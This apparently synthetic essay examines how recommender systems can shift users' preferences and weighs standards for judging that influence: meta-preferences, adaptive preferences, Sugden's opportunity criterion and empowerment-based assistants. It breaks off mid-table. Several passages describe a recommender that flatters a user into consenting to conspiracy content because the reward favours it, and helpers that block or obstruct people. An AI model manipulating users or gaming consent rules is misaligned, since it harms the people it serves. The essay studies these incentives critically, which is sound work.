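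A preference about preferences is called a meta-preference. Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, argue that no safeguard can distinguish welcome influence from manipulation without knowledge of the user's meta-preferences. Suppose two viewers watch the same operas on the same site and come to like opera equally. One had always hoped to, while the other had dreaded becoming an opera lover. A causal model of the system's effects cannot distinguish these cases, because the system affected both viewers in the same way and they differ only in what they wanted to become.

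Ashton and Franklin use this argument against several safeguards, including Carroll and colleagues' penalty for moving away from natural preference shifts and Farquhar and colleagues' path-specific objectives. It works well against the penalty because the penalty treats both viewers alike. Path-specific objectives allow both changes but encourage neither. Ashton and Franklin consider this a failure too, because it can leave people stuck with preferences they want to lose. One of them, for example, dislikes mushrooms and wishes he didn't, since he feels he is missing out.

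A designer might confuse several attitudes that people have toward their own preferences. Someone with a guilty pleasure likes a film and wishes they didn't, but may not want to lose the taste. A conative preference is about what one will want in future, such as wanting to come to like mushrooms. People also have preference-change preferences, which concern how their preferences change. For example, a viewer might be happy to develop a taste for opera by exploring it, but object if a site had planned the change.

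A designer could measure these by asking users. Ashton and Franklin suggest that a recommender could predict how an item would change the user's preferences and ask for consent before showing it, like a film classification board's warning. It could also show users what it has inferred, such as a liking for 1970s musicals, and ask whether that fits how they see themselves. The second idea is much easier to carry out, because asking for consent requires predicting how an item will change one particular person, and even average effects on large groups are hard to measure.

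The argument also assumes that meta-preferences deserve more weight than the preferences they are about. This is plausible for Frankfurt's addict, but someone who enjoys comedies and wishes they didn't may have picked up the wish from snobbish friends. A site that weaned them off comedies would then be acting on their friends' snobbery. A meta-preference may also form too late to be useful. The client already has one when they go to a therapist, but the pupil may have started wanting to like maths only after they came to like it.

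Ashton and Franklin think that meta-preferences are more stable than other preferences. A nearby fast-food restaurant may change what someone wants for lunch without changing their wish to be healthy, although a chronic illness might change that wish too. They concede that a recommender could try to change people's meta-preferences and then change their other preferences with their permission. They say it is unknown how easy this would be.

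The reward for doing so is easier to work out. Suppose a system needs Bob's consent before it shows him conspiracy theories, and can get it by spending two steps telling him how open-minded he is, each of which he scores at 0. As before, the first conspiracy theory then scores −100 and each later one 100. Over five steps the system earns 100, compared with 50 for leaving Bob alone, while over four steps it earns 0, compared with 40. Without the consent rule, influencing Bob earned more than leaving him alone in any interaction of three or more steps, so the rule delays the incentive by two steps but doesn't remove it.

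Appealing to Bob's meta-preferences, such as what he thinks of his new open-mindedness, wouldn't help, because the system could change those too. Recording them before he first uses the system would protect him, but it risks locking them in. A designer could instead have a third party ask users, and a comparison group that doesn't use the system, how willing they are to let the system change them. If willingness rises only among users, their consent is weaker evidence that the changes are good for them.

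### How the preference came about

Another approach is to look at a preference's history. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the philosopher Jon Elster discusses the fable of a fox who can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. If welfare consisted only of satisfying preferences, the fox would lose nothing by going without. Elster objects that the fox dislikes the grapes only because he can't have them, so his dislike is no evidence that he is as well off without them. Philosophers call this an adaptive preference. For Elster, such preferences form without the person's knowledge, unlike a deliberate decision to want less.

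This applies to a feed that rarely offers documentaries. If its viewers come to find documentaries dull, their contentment with comedies doesn't show that the feed suits them. But they may also have learned that they like comedies, and Elster doesn't object to preferences that change through learning. He suggests checking whether the change reverses. Someone who moves from the country to the city and comes to prefer it may have discovered what cities offer. If they prefer the country again soon after moving back, they were probably just getting used to wherever they lived.

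A site could run this check by offering both kinds of film equally for a few months. If viewers' interest in documentaries returns, their preference for comedies was probably an adaptation. The check is less reliable when the preference persists, because a preference can last without being a discovery, as when a smoker's craving outlasts the supply of cigarettes.

Donald Bruckner argues in *In Defense of Adaptive Preferences* (2009) that many adaptive preferences are rational and worth satisfying. For example, a runner who will never be fast enough to compete might come to care about coaching instead. The runner has this preference because competing was out of reach, but it would be strange to conclude that coaching does the runner no good. Bruckner separates good adaptive preferences from bad ones by whether the person endorses them on reflection. The runner's preference passes this test,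 but the endorsement may itself be adaptive. If the feed's viewers hear often enough that documentaries are for bores, they may reflect on their boredom with documentaries and endorse it.

In *Autonomy and Personal History* (1991), John Christman proposed assessing how a desire formed instead of the desire itself. On this account, a desire is a person's own if they didn't resist its development while paying attention to it, or wouldn't have resisted if they had paid attention. The person must also be minimally rational, not deceiving themselves, and free from anything that would have prevented them from reflecting properly.

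The tutor and the therapist should usually pass, because their methods still work once explained. The advertiser's case is less clear. Most people know that adverts are meant to make them want things, and the man may not mind and still want the watch. To test the feed, a site could tell a random sample of viewers how and why their recommendations had changed, for instance that it showed more comedies because comedy fans watch for longer. It could then record how many object, change their settings or ask for the old mix. If few do, this is some evidence that they accept the process.

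People's judgment of a feed is weaker evidence if the feed has changed them. Brown (2025) argues in *Recommended Selves* that recommendation algorithms can influence who people are as well as what they do. Bob might read a full account of how the system converted him to conspiracy theories and feel grateful. Christman could reply that the theories had damaged Bob's ability to reflect, which may be true. But somebody then has to decide what counts as damage without relying on Bob's opinion.

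Nora Ammann's *The Value Change Problem* (2023), a series of essays about AI, argues that a change in someone's values is legitimate to the extent that they direct it themselves, and illegitimate if the process undermines their ability to do so. This standard of self-determination allows AI systems to help people change, and it gives designers something to measure besides approval. Designers could check whether users still come across arguments against their new views, can easily leave or reset the system, and do so when they have reason to. By this standard, a good tutor makes pupils less dependent on tutoring, and a feed that makes viewers less able to choose films for themselves does badly even if they love the films.

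A preference may be worth satisfying even if it was formed in a bad way. The viewer who now prefers comedies enjoys them, and withholding them would reduce that enjoyment without undoing what the feed did. How a preference was formed therefore matters more for judging whether a system should have caused the change than for deciding what to do afterwards. A site could show these viewers comedies but not reward its recommender in training for the extra satisfaction that came from changing their tastes. Bob is a harder case once converted, because each further conspiracy theory he sees may make it harder for him to reconsider.

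### What a designer would measure

*Like It or Not* (Khosrowi and Beck, 2026) argues that these disputes have barely reached the companies and researchers who build recommenders. Researchers commonly justify recommenders by saying that they estimate users' preferences and find items that are good for users. This justification needs an account of how choices relate to preferences and how preferences relate to welfare, but Khosrowi and Beck find no coherent one in the field. They say that most researchers rely instead on economic theories that later work in philosophy and the behavioural sciences has contradicted. If they are right, a designer would first have to say which preferences matter for welfare and then show that clicks carry information about those preferences, so a more accurate model of clicks would not solve the problem.

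Kanwal and Tran propose five conditions on how a system may change someone's preferences. They treat a person as having several layers of preference, from immediate wants through practical goals and a sense of identity to lasting values. The table applies four of the conditions to Bob and to the tutor's pupil.

| Condition | What the designer measures | Bob becomes a conspiracy theorist | A pupil comes to enjoy maths |
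|---|---|---|---|
| Inner coherence | How much the person's layers of preference favour different choices | Could pass once all his layers agree | Could fail at first, when homework conflicts with immediate wants |
| Reflective endorsement | Whether the person, looking back at the end, would have preferred a different course | Passes | Passes |
| Bounded influence | How far preferences move from a baseline | Fails if the limit is strict | Fails if the limit is strict and the baseline is no tutor |
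| Epistemic integrity | Whether false beliefs that affect preferences get worse | Fails | Passes |

The fifth condition is that a system should keep people's options open when it is unsure what they want. Of the four conditions in the table, only epistemic integrity clearly separates Bob from the pupil, because conspiracy theories are false. That condition would not apply to a feed that gave someone a taste for comedies without misleading them. Reflective endorsement uses the person's final preferences, which the system can influence.

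Bounded influence is the most developed of the conditions. Let $\pi$ be the system's policy, $\pi_0$ the baseline and $\theta_t$ the person's preferences at time $t$. Influence at that time is the distance between average preferences under the two policies,

$$\Delta_\theta(t) = d\big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\theta_t],\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[\theta_t]\big)$$

and the total over all steps must stay within a budget $B$. This counts a lasting change again at every step. If a tutor raises a pupil's interest in maths by 1 and it stays there, the total grows by 1 each week and uses up a budget of 50 within a year. Kanwal and Tran suggest comparing an educational system with a human tutor, which would help. The use of averages can also hide influence. If a feed moved half of its viewers towards comedy and the other half equally far away from it, the average would stay at the baseline and the measured influence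 would be zero.

Kanwal and Tran also cap $\Delta_\theta(t)$ at each step to limit how fast preferences change. But the cap limits how far preferences have moved by that step, however slowly they moved. A designer who wants to limit speed would have to measure how much that distance grows from one step to the next.

Unlike Ashton and Franklin, who want to learn each user's own meta-preferences, they have the designer impose the conditions they call meta-preferences. They acknowledge that other conditions are possible and that a baseline of no intervention is unsuitable when someone's existing preferences reflect addiction or discrimination. They also argue that requirements should be stricter for systems with more influence, which seems sensible given how much there is to measure.

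Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would judge an AI system by standards that suit its role and that the people it affects have negotiated and agreed on. This offers a simple explanation of why a therapist may influence people in ways an advertiser may not. Clients go to therapists for help in changing, and the profession has rules about how to provide it. A designer might judge a tutoring system by whether it explains its answers and whether pupils can later solve problems alone. A feed's role is harder to define because viewers may want entertainment, its owner wants revenue, and neither has agreed to the other's terms. A standard for feeds would depend on how much power each side had in the negotiation.

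*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) objects to purified preferences and meta-preferences on more general grounds. As with pruning, someone has to decide what counts as full information or as a distorting condition. The paper adds that a ranking omits the reasons behind it. A person who puts work before friends has the same ranking whether they are ambitious or giving in to social pressure.

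Edelman and colleagues propose an alternative, a thick model of value, which represents what people care about, why they care about it, and how it relates to their other values. In one of their examples, an AI assistant learns that a user who asks about health cares about vitality and joy, not about living as long as possible. A designer of a social media feed would try to measure whether people had the kind of connection with others that they value, and would not substitute time spent scrolling. Edelman and colleagues want such models to distinguish changes that people would endorse after deliberation from those caused by manipulation or outside pressure.

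They describe the approach as still mostly theoretical, with few implementations. It also requires someone to decide what can count as a value, although they compare this to a grammar, which limits how people can form sentences without deciding what people say. A more practical difficulty is learning people's reasons from what they tell the system. If an assistant suggests "vitality and joy" and the user agrees, the assistant may have discovered a value the user already held or supplied a new one. A designer could check by having different assistants, or a human interviewer, ask the same person without suggesting an answer.

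When none of these measurements gives a clear result, a system could be more cautious about what it recommends. *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (2026) proposes that a recommender should estimate whether a suggestion would leave the user better off. If the answer is uncertain or probably no, the recommender should either make no suggestion or choose one that is less likely to turn out badly. This suits a travel app, whose users can find a restaurant without its help. To make no suggestion, a feed that plays one video after another would have to stop and let viewers search for themselves.

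## Can opportunity replace preference as the standard of welfare?

Viewers who search for themselves can watch whatever they feel like, even if it conflicts with what they wanted yesterday. Robert Sugden, the critic of nudges and purified preferences, thinks economists should value this freedom instead of trying to work out what people really want. In *The opportunity criterion* (2004), he proposed a standard that does not require consistent preferences.

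The opportunity standard appeals to anyone worried about systems that shape tastes. If we judge a film site by what its viewers are free to choose rather than by how satisfied they are, the site can't improve its rating by making them fonder of comedy, because the same films are on offer.

In *The community of advantage* (2019), a summary of his 2018 book of that name, Sugden gives two versions of the criterion. The first, for one person, is that more opportunity is better than less, including the opportunity to change one's mind later. The second applies to people together, because what one person can buy in a market depends on what others choose to sell. It is roughly that they should have as much opportunity as possible to make any voluntary exchange they might want. "Might" covers every preference a person could plausibly have, whether or not they have it now.

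Sugden, in *A response to six comments on The Community of Advantage*, compares this to choosing a pension at 30. A 30-year-old can't know whether at 80 they will want to spend the money on a cruise, care or a home for stray dogs, but they can still tell that a larger pension is better than a smaller one.

### The responsible person

The pension argument works only for people who are willing to leave later decisions to their later selves. Joe's choice of cake or fruit depends on the layout of the counter. Economists often describe someone like him as several selves with different preferences, and then have to decide which self's preferences count. Sugden instead describes a single continuing person who accepts both choices as his own even though they conflict, and calls this person a responsible agent.

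In *Opportunity and preference learning*, a reply to the economist Christian Schubert, Sugden accepts that this ideal has something in common with Disraeli's maxim "never complain, never explain". Responsible agents owe nobody a reason for their private choices and don't complain to others about the results. They need not act on impulse, since they can deliberate when they choose or cultivate new tastes beforehand.

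This is a reasonable attitude for someone whose tastes drift on their own. It is harder for Bob to adopt, because a system turned him into a conspiracy theorist. Bob left his later decisions to his later self, but the system played a large part in shaping that self.

### The criterion in an exchange economy

Sugden (2016), in *Characterising competitive equilibrium in terms of opportunity*, gives a formal version. Each person starts with some goods, one of which is money, and can trade them. Person $i$'s trade $q_i$ lists how much of each good they gain or lose, and their opportunity set $O_i$ contains the trades they are free to choose. A combination of trades is feasible if the gains and losses of each good $g$ cancel out:

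$$\sum_i q_{i,g} = 0$$

A trade is dominated if $O_i$ contains another trade that leaves the person with more money and the same amount of everything else. The model's only assumption about what people want is that they always value having more money, and this definition relies on it.

An economy meets the opportunity criterion under two conditions. First, the trades people actually choose must be feasible together. Second, for every other feasible combination of trades, either everyone must be free to make their part of it or at least one person's part must be dominated. A stronger version applies the second condition to every group of people who trade only among themselves.

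Sugden proves that the strong criterion holds whenever everyone can trade at the same prices and the market clears, meaning that the trades people choose are feasible together. Let $p_g$ be the price of good $g$, with the price of money set at 1. At market prices, person $i$'s trade has a net value of

$$v_i = \sum_g p_g\, q_{i,g}$$

When a group trades among themselves, whatever one member receives another gives up. The market value of what each member receives, minus the market value of what they give up, therefore adds up to zero across the group, so either every member's net value is zero or at least one is negative. If all are zero, each member could make their part of the deal, or do better, at market prices. If one is negative, that member could have the same goods and more money by trading at market prices, so their part of the deal is dominated.

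Suppose a book sells for £5 on the market, and Ann considers selling her copy to Ben for £4. Ben can't buy the book for £4 on the market, but Ann's side of the deal is dominated because she could get £5 elsewhere. Under the criterion, the missing deal is therefore not a loss of opportunity.

The proof doesn't depend on what people prefer or whether their choices are consistent. Sugden presents the result as a counterpart to the standard theorems about competitive markets, which do assume consistent preferences. Like the usual idea of economic efficiency, the criterion doesn't account for distribution, so an economy can meet it even if some people can afford almost nothing.

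### Paying to go round in circles

A common worry about people with inconsistent preferences is that someone will use them as a money pump, offering them a series of trades that they accept individually but that together leave them poorer. Suppose Clara owns a red coat. She prefers blue to red, green to blue and red to green, and will pay £1 for each swap. A trader can sell her all three swaps, leaving her with the same red coat and £3 less, and then start again.

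In Sugden's 2004 model, traders compete to profit from consumers like Clara. A second trader who charges 80p a swap takes the first trader's business and earns £2.40 a round, until a third undercuts them. This continues until nobody makes a profit from her and each coat has a single price at which anyone can buy or sell it. The prices might then be £20 for red, £21 for blue and £22 for green.

| Clara's swap | With one trader | With competing traders |
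|---|---|---|
| Red for blue | Pays £1 | Pays £1 |
| Blue for green | Pays £1 | Pays £1 |
| Green for red | Pays £1 | Receives £2 |
| Whole round | Loses £3 | Loses nothing |

The result is the same for any three prices, because each price is added once and subtracted once over a full round. If each swap cost the traders 10p in handling, Clara would lose 30p a round, but she would be paying for a service. Sugden concludes that the overall effects of money pumps are benign in a competitive environment. Competition also explains why the criterion holds. If people might want a trade that nobody offers, a trader could profit by offering it.

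*How the market responds to dynamically inconsistent preferences* (McQuillin and Sugden, 2012) extends the analysis to several periods, where people can store goods and their preferences may conflict over time. McQuillin and Sugden again find that competitive markets are efficient at giving people opportunities to get what they want.

Inconsistent people are not always easy to exploit. Cubitt and Sugden (2001) show in *On money pumps* that behaviour can break all the standard rules of consistency and still be invulnerable to money pumps. But *Changing Tastes and Effective Consistency* finds that a consumer whose tastes change is in general vulnerable, although she can't be led to impoverish herself in a market if her preferences meet a further condition. To exploit her, a trader has to find the right offers and make them in the right order, which is much easier for a system that records her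 response to every offer than for a shopkeeper who sees her twice a year.

### One system instead of many traders

Suppose the coats are costumes for a character in an online game, and only the game's owner can sell them. Clara still pays £1 a swap, but now nobody can undercut the price. Other games could help her only by drawing her away from this one altogether. The owner's system can also learn which costume to offer next and how much she will pay. Sugden would not defend this arrangement, since he supports rules against cartels and the exploitation of monopoly power. His theorem doesn't apply to a seller without competitors.

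Personalised prices break another condition, that everyone can trade on the same terms. Sugden considers an economy of two people and two prices, say £4 and £6. The first person can buy at £4 or sell at £6, while the second can only buy at £6 or sell at £4. This arrangement meets even the strong criterion, because the second person has nobody else to trade with. But the strong criterion fails if the economy contains two copies of each person, because the two who get the bad terms could trade with each other at £5 and neither is free to do so.

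Sugden proves that if an economy meets the strong criterion no matter how many copies of it we combine, everyone in it must be trading at almost the same prices. A large shopping site that charges customers different prices and stops them from reselling to each other would therefore fail the criterion. It would fail even if no customer noticed or minded, which makes the criterion a more useful test than asking customers whether they are satisfied.

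A free video site has no price for rivals to undercut, so they compete for viewers' time, and one way to win it is to make their own sites harder to stop watching. The proof relies on people always wanting more of the currency. If time were the currency, a film with four minutes of adverts would be dominated by the same film with two, but someone enjoying a film isn't trying to save the minutes they spend watching it.

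One condition for markets to clear is that whoever sets the prices can predict what people will choose in total, even if each person's choices are inconsistent. A learning system easily meets this condition. Sugden shows that market-clearing prices exist if, in addition, demand changes smoothly with price and people want more money when other goods get expensive enough.

In the model, choices can depend on context, but the context is a fixed feature of the economy. A recommender can change the context for each viewer every day. Suppose a shop charges everyone the same competitive prices but arranges its pages so that most people buy the headphones with the highest profit margin. (Some margin can survive competition in practice, though not in Sugden's model.) Customers can still buy any other pair, so the arrangement satisfies the criterion.

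### Options that people can find

In Human and Jones's simulated headphone shop, the order of the products greatly affected how many visitors picked their best match, although every version offered the same range. The group that saw products ordered by household income did worst. It was also the only group that could spend any amount, so by Sugden's criterion for individuals it had the most opportunity.

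People may not notice an option, or may know it exists but lack the time to find it. Suppose a video site shows 40 films per page, and a viewer spends ten seconds on each page and gives up after two minutes. They can reach 12 pages, or 480 films. If the site adds 500 comedies at the front of the catalogue, it offers more films, but the viewer can no longer reach any of the films they could reach before.

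Sugden could reply that a documentary on the first page and the same documentary on page 20 are different options, because the second takes more effort to find. This is sensible, but the criterion then can't rank the old and new sets of options. The viewer has gained some easy-to-find comedies and lost some easy-to-find documentaries, so neither set contains the other.

Sugden accepts some regulation of hidden prices and says his approach can support certain rules against spurious complexity in pricing. He also discusses insurance customers who don't read all the small print when they renew. Most would probably admit this, so they could reasonably approve of a regulator that makes companies display the most important clauses prominently.

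Sugden is less willing to accept Sunstein's case for fuel-economy standards for cars, which is that buyers give too little attention to fuel costs even when the labels are clear. Sugden objects that this argument can't be addressed to the buyers unless they agree that they make this mistake. His objection follows from his contractarian approach, in which an economist advises citizens on agreements that each would find beneficial, rather than advising a government on what is good for them.

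This approach works less well for influence that people can't detect. An insurance customer knows about the small print, but a viewer may not know that a site has rearranged its films because of what they clicked last week. Sugden's reasoning could support a rule that requires sites to tell viewers about the rearranging and let them turn it off, if viewers accept that they would otherwise not notice it. He also holds that a person isn't less autonomous just because context affects their choices. For him, autonomy is just the feeling of being in control, which a viewer who clicks whatever is at the top can still have.

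Sugden also doubts that too much choice is a serious problem. He points out that later research did not replicate a well-known experiment in which shoppers who could sample 24 jams bought less often than those who could sample six. He adds that Walmart and Amazon have succeeded by offering enormous ranges of products. Amazon's success is weak evidence, because its customers also get a search box and a ranking. It suggests that people like a large range when someone sorts it for them, and they then depend on whoever sorts it.

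### Why counting options is a poor measure

A criterion that compares two sets only when one contains the other can't settle many practical disputes. The simplest way to extend it is to count the options. Prasanta Pattanaik and Yongsheng Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, showed that three plausible axioms lead to exactly this. Write $A \succsim B$ if menu $A$ gives at least as much freedom as menu $B$, $\succ$ if it gives more and $\sim$ if they give the same amount. The axioms are:

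- $\{x\} \sim \{y\}$: all menus with a single option give the same freedom, since none offers a choice.
- $\{x, y\} \succ \{x\}$: two different options give more freedom than one of them alone.
- If $x$ is in neither $A$ nor $B$, then $A \succsim B$ exactly when $A \cup \{x\} \succsim B \cup \{x\}$: adding the same new option to both menus doesn't change their ranking.

The only transitive ranking that satisfies all three axioms ranks menus by their number of options, with more options giving more freedom. This is a problem when some options are similar. By the first axiom, a menu that contains only a documentary gives the same freedom as one that contains only a comedy. If another, very similar comedy is added to both menus, the third axiom implies that they still give the same freedom, although the first now offers two kinds of film and the second offers one. Pattanaik and Xu recognised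 that their third axiom ignores how similar the options are.

In *Welfare, Preference and Freedom* (1991), Amartya Sen replied that we can't judge how much freedom a menu gives without considering what people value. Otherwise, three options that someone finds bad, awful and gruesome would count as giving them as much freedom as three they find good or wonderful.

Sen's point is convincing for people whose preferences the menu doesn't affect. But if we measure freedom by current preferences, a system can raise the measure by changing those preferences. Suppose we value a menu by its best option. A viewer who values documentaries at 1 and comedies at 0 gets more from a menu of documentaries than from a menu of comedies. If their taste for comedy rises by 1.5, the menu of comedies becomes the better one, even though its films are the same.

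As a compromise, Sugden and Peter Jones suggested in 1982 measuring how well a menu serves the range of preferences that would be reasonable for someone in the person's position. A menu with both kinds of film does better by this measure than a menu of comedies, and changing one viewer's tastes does not change the result. But somebody has to decide which preferences are reasonable, and Fumagalli (2022), in *Preferences versus opportunities*, argues that this brings back the difficulties that Sugden finds in reconstructing what people would ideally want. Fumagalli adds that attempts to measure the variety of options also have implausible results, because either variety or the number of options tends to dominate.

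Sugden has since extended his market criterion in a way that avoids counting. He imagines two economies that can't trade with each other, each with a competitive market. If the two markets merge into a single competitive one, every group can still make all its earlier exchanges, or better ones, and some groups can make new ones. Opportunity in the market as a whole therefore increases, even though price changes leave some individuals with fewer options. The same reasoning would favour letting the users of two resale sites trade with each other.

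### Wanting fewer options

People sometimes want to restrict their own choices. A viewer might set a one-hour limit at six o'clock because they know they will want to keep watching at seven. If the site adds a button that cancels the limit, the viewer gains an option but loses the binding limit they wanted. Schubert's article, also called *Opportunity and preference learning* (2015), objects that Sugden's standard assumes people would reject all such self-constraint. It argues that the responsible person lacks psychological substance and is hardly a convincing role model.

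Sugden's formal analysis gives no value to opportunities to restrict one's later opportunities, so it implies that a site that abolished its time limits would take nothing of value from its viewers. He replies that the practical question is whether the law should enforce restrictions that a person once wanted and no longer does. Competitive markets sell people devices for constraining themselves, but they also sell ways to escape those constraints. Some constraints can therefore work only if the law forbids certain voluntary trades.

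Sugden accepts that some people would choose constraints enforced by others, for instance to resist a harmful addiction, but regards these cases as exceptional. Fumagalli disagrees, pointing out that people often restrict their short-term options to protect their long-term ones. Sugden later admitted that his book was perhaps too casual in doubting that self-control problems are common. A video site also has a conflict of interest that a maker of locks and timers does not, because it supplies both the time limit and the button that cancels it, and may earn more when viewers press the button.

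Dold and Rizzo (2021), in *The limits of opportunity-only*, argue that Sugden's criterion neglects personal agency and the way choices depend on context. In his reply, Sugden discusses one of their examples, a small German town where a hypermarket opens. He imagines residents who want to stay away because they fear how it will change their preferences, but can't resist its range and low prices. The new preferences might also spread from its customers to people who never shop there. Sugden concedes that his book doesn't consider this. Recommendations could have the same effect, since someone who never uses a feed may still pick up tastes from friends who do.

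Schubert proposes valuing the opportunity to learn new preferences instead. Sugden asks readers to imagine choosing between a well-stocked supermarket and a shop that sells only unfamiliar, esoteric goods for their weekly shopping. Most people would pick the supermarket, so he thinks that learning new tastes can supplement ordinary opportunity but not replace it. That seems right for groceries, but it helps less with a personalised feed, where a viewer may never see the unfamiliar films and so wouldn't know to ask for them.

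### Being able to choose well

*Taking psychology seriously* criticises Sugden using self-determination theory, which holds that people need to feel autonomous and competent. It argues that having many options isn't enough to make people feel in control of their actions, and that they also need agentic capabilities, such as the ability to weigh their options and reflect on what they want.

Sugden agrees that a sense of competence and autonomy contributes to most people's well-being, but he says that, like health, it is something people can pursue by choosing among their options. For example, they can take a more interesting job for less money. On this view, opportunity comes first because it lets people decide for themselves how much agency matters.

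This is a fair answer for someone who is already able to make that decision. But a viewer whose feed has left them less able to choose films can't easily use that ability to recover it. Health has a similar problem in extreme cases, since some illnesses make people less able to look after themselves.

Sen's *Rationality and Freedom* (2002) draws a broader distinction between the opportunity aspect of freedom, which concerns what people can actually achieve, and the process aspect, which concerns how the choice comes about, including whether they make it themselves. If a site automatically plays the documentary that a viewer was about to pick, the viewer gets the film they wanted, but the site has chosen it. Many people wouldn't mind this for a film but would object strongly if someone else cast their vote, even for the candidate they were about to choose.

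For Sen, freedom of process also includes being able to examine and revise one's own preferences. He can therefore object to what happened to Bob in a way that Sugden can't, provided the conspiracy theories made Bob less able to question them. But this objection requires someone to judge how well Bob can reflect. Sugden wants to avoid such judgments because making them means respecting a person's choices only if that person reasons well enough.

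### Preferences or opportunities

Van Emmerick and Dold (2022), in *Opportunity, not Welfare*, recommend opportunity as a standard for judging laws, because laws can change the preferences economists use to assess them. In one example, a rule that makes drivers pay for accidents only when they were negligent seems cheaper at first than one that always makes them pay. But under the first rule, pedestrians may become more afraid of walking, and drivers who injure someone may suffer more than they expected. The second rule could then be cheaper when judged by the preferences people end up with. Van Emmerick and Dold see no clear way to decide which preferences should count.

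Fumagalli accepts that preference-based standards have serious problems but denies that opportunity is a more reliable basis for judging welfare. People don't always value having more options, and some options make everyone worse off. For instance, two people who would otherwise cooperate may both lose if each gains the option of cheating the other. Fumagalli also argues that economists can often reconstruct informed preferences well enough to be useful, even when people's choices are inconsistent.

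This defence works better when the preferences existed before the system did. If a site hides a price, an economist can estimate what customers would have bought had they known it. But if the site has changed what viewers want, better information may only confirm the new preference. Opportunity has an advantage here because nobody has to decide whether the old or the new preference counts.

### Checking what a system leaves open

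Suppose a viewer watches either a documentary or a comedy on each of two days. If the site offers both kinds each day, four sequences are possible: two documentaries, two comedies, or one of each in either order. If the site offers both on the first day but then repeats whichever kind the viewer chose, only two documentaries or two comedies are possible. The first policy allows every sequence the second does and two more, so it is better by Sugden's criterion. This is true whatever the viewer wants on the second day, even if the first film changed their preference.

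An auditor could therefore test a site without knowing anyone's preferences. They could create accounts with different viewing histories and check whether each can still reach the same films, at the same price and with about as much effort. The test has to include effort because a site could keep every documentary in its catalogue but move them all to page 20 of the feed. The auditor would also need to decide how much extra searching counts as losing an option. Sugden's theory doesn't include a threshold, but the site's records of how far people scroll would be a reasonable guide.

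The auditor could check whether Bob can reset his recommendations, leave for another service without losing his contacts, and still get ordinary news as easily as someone who never saw a conspiracy theory. A system that fails these checks has reduced Bob's opportunities, however satisfied he is. If the system passes, he can go back to his old reading habits, although he may never want to.

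## Can a system enlarge people's options without learning what they want?

If an auditor can check how many films viewers can still reach, developers can train a system to raise that number. The system would earn reward for expanding people's options, without estimating what any of them wants. This removes one incentive for steering, because a system with no estimate of a person's goal can't gain by shifting that estimate towards a goal that is easier to satisfy. But the developers still need a way to measure people's options.

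### Control in bits

The usual measure is empowerment, which Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv proposed in 2005. Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, define the empowerment of someone in state $s$ as

$$\mathcal{E}(s) = \max_{p(\vec{A} \mid s)} \big[ H(S_T \mid s) - H(S_T \mid \vec{A}, s) \big]$$

$\vec{A}$ is a sequence of $T$ actions and $S_T$ is the state after them. The first $H$ is an observer's uncertainty about that state, in bits, and the second is the uncertainty that remains once the observer learns the person's actions. The difference is the information that the actions carry about the outcome. The maximum covers every way of choosing actions, including ways the person would never use. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) describes this maximising behaviour as a way to score the state, not a model of what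 the person will do.

Suppose a woman stands in a room two squares wide and two squares long. She has two moves, and with each she can step to a neighbouring square or stay put. With the door shut, she can finish on any of the four squares. Her moves fully determine where she finishes, so the second term is zero. The first term is largest when all four squares are equally likely, which gives $\log_2 4 = 2$ bits. If somebody opens the door beside her, she can also reach the square outside and the three other squares next to it. That makes eight squares, or 3 bits.

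If a machine put her on one of the eight squares at random, her empowerment would be zero, because her actions wouldn't affect where she ended up.

Du and colleagues illustrate the measure with a robot that can open several doors. One is too small for the person and another leads to a place that a different door already reaches, so opening them adds nothing. But any new place counts in full, even if nobody would want to go there. Like other ways of counting options, the measure ignores how similar the options are. A choice among 40 nearly identical comedies counts as 5.3 bits, while a choice between a comedy and a documentary counts as 1 bit.

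The result also depends on what the person can notice. *Prediction and Empowerment* (2026) proves that people's control over what they observe can't exceed their control over where they end up, and is usually lower if some places look the same. If the hall outside the room is dark and the woman can't tell its four squares apart, she can bring about only five different views, or 2.3 bits. A designer who counts squares would still credit her with 3 bits, and would do so even if she didn't know the door was open.

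### Early helpers

Du and colleagues first tested the idea on a grid where a simulated person heads for a goal but can't move heavy blocks, while an assistant can. In one set of 100 trials, the person started in the centre with blocks on all four sides. With an assistant that maximised the person's empowerment, the person always reached the goal, in 4.8 steps on average. With an assistant that inferred the goal from the person's moves, the person also always reached it, in 2.6 steps on average, if the assistant had only two candidate goals and one was right. The second assistant's success rate fell to 55% when neither candidate was right, and to 50% when every square was a candidate. It sometimes put a block on top of the goal, and the person then waited beside the block, giving no further clues.

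Du and colleagues also had 20 people play a game in which the player lands a spacecraft with help from an AI copilot. The copilot could override the controls but couldn't see the landing site. People landed successfully 17% of the time with an ordinary copilot and 33% with one that earned a bonus for empowerment. Exact empowerment takes too long to compute during a game, so the bonus was the spread of final positions across ten random simulated flights. Both copilots also earned reward for landing at the right site, so the experiment didn't test empowerment alone. When the bonus was too large, the copilot hovered and kept the player from landing. They concluded that inferring goals is better when a system can do it accurately.

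In *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards*, Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques (2021) trained helpers to increase the number or variety of states that another agent, the leader, could reach. They relied on earlier theoretical work showing that having more reachable states is useful for most goals. In one test, a helper distributed three kinds of resource between two simulated consumers, each of whom used only two kinds. The consumers failed to get what they wanted about 8% of the time, the same rate as with a helper trained on their actual preferences, compared with 34% when resources were distributed randomly.

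On one grid, though, the leader's reward was at the end of a narrow corridor. Some helpers that looked only a few steps ahead stood in the entrance and kept the leader out, because the leader could reach fewer places from inside a dead end. Franzmeyer and colleagues found that looking further ahead prevented this, but they don't claim that it always will. A video site with a similar objective might steer viewers away from a ten-part series, because starting one leaves fewer evenings free for other things.

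### The control that people use

Myers, Ellis and colleagues made the idea practical in larger settings by dropping the maximum (*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, 2024). Their measure, effective empowerment, is the amount of information people's actions carry about later states, given how people actually behave. An assistant can estimate it from records of actions and what followed. They tested it in Overcooked, a cooking game, with a simulated cook trained to imitate human players. The table shows the average score in three kitchens.

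| Kitchen | Effective empowerment | Inferred reward | Du and colleagues' method | Random assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
| Coordination Ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
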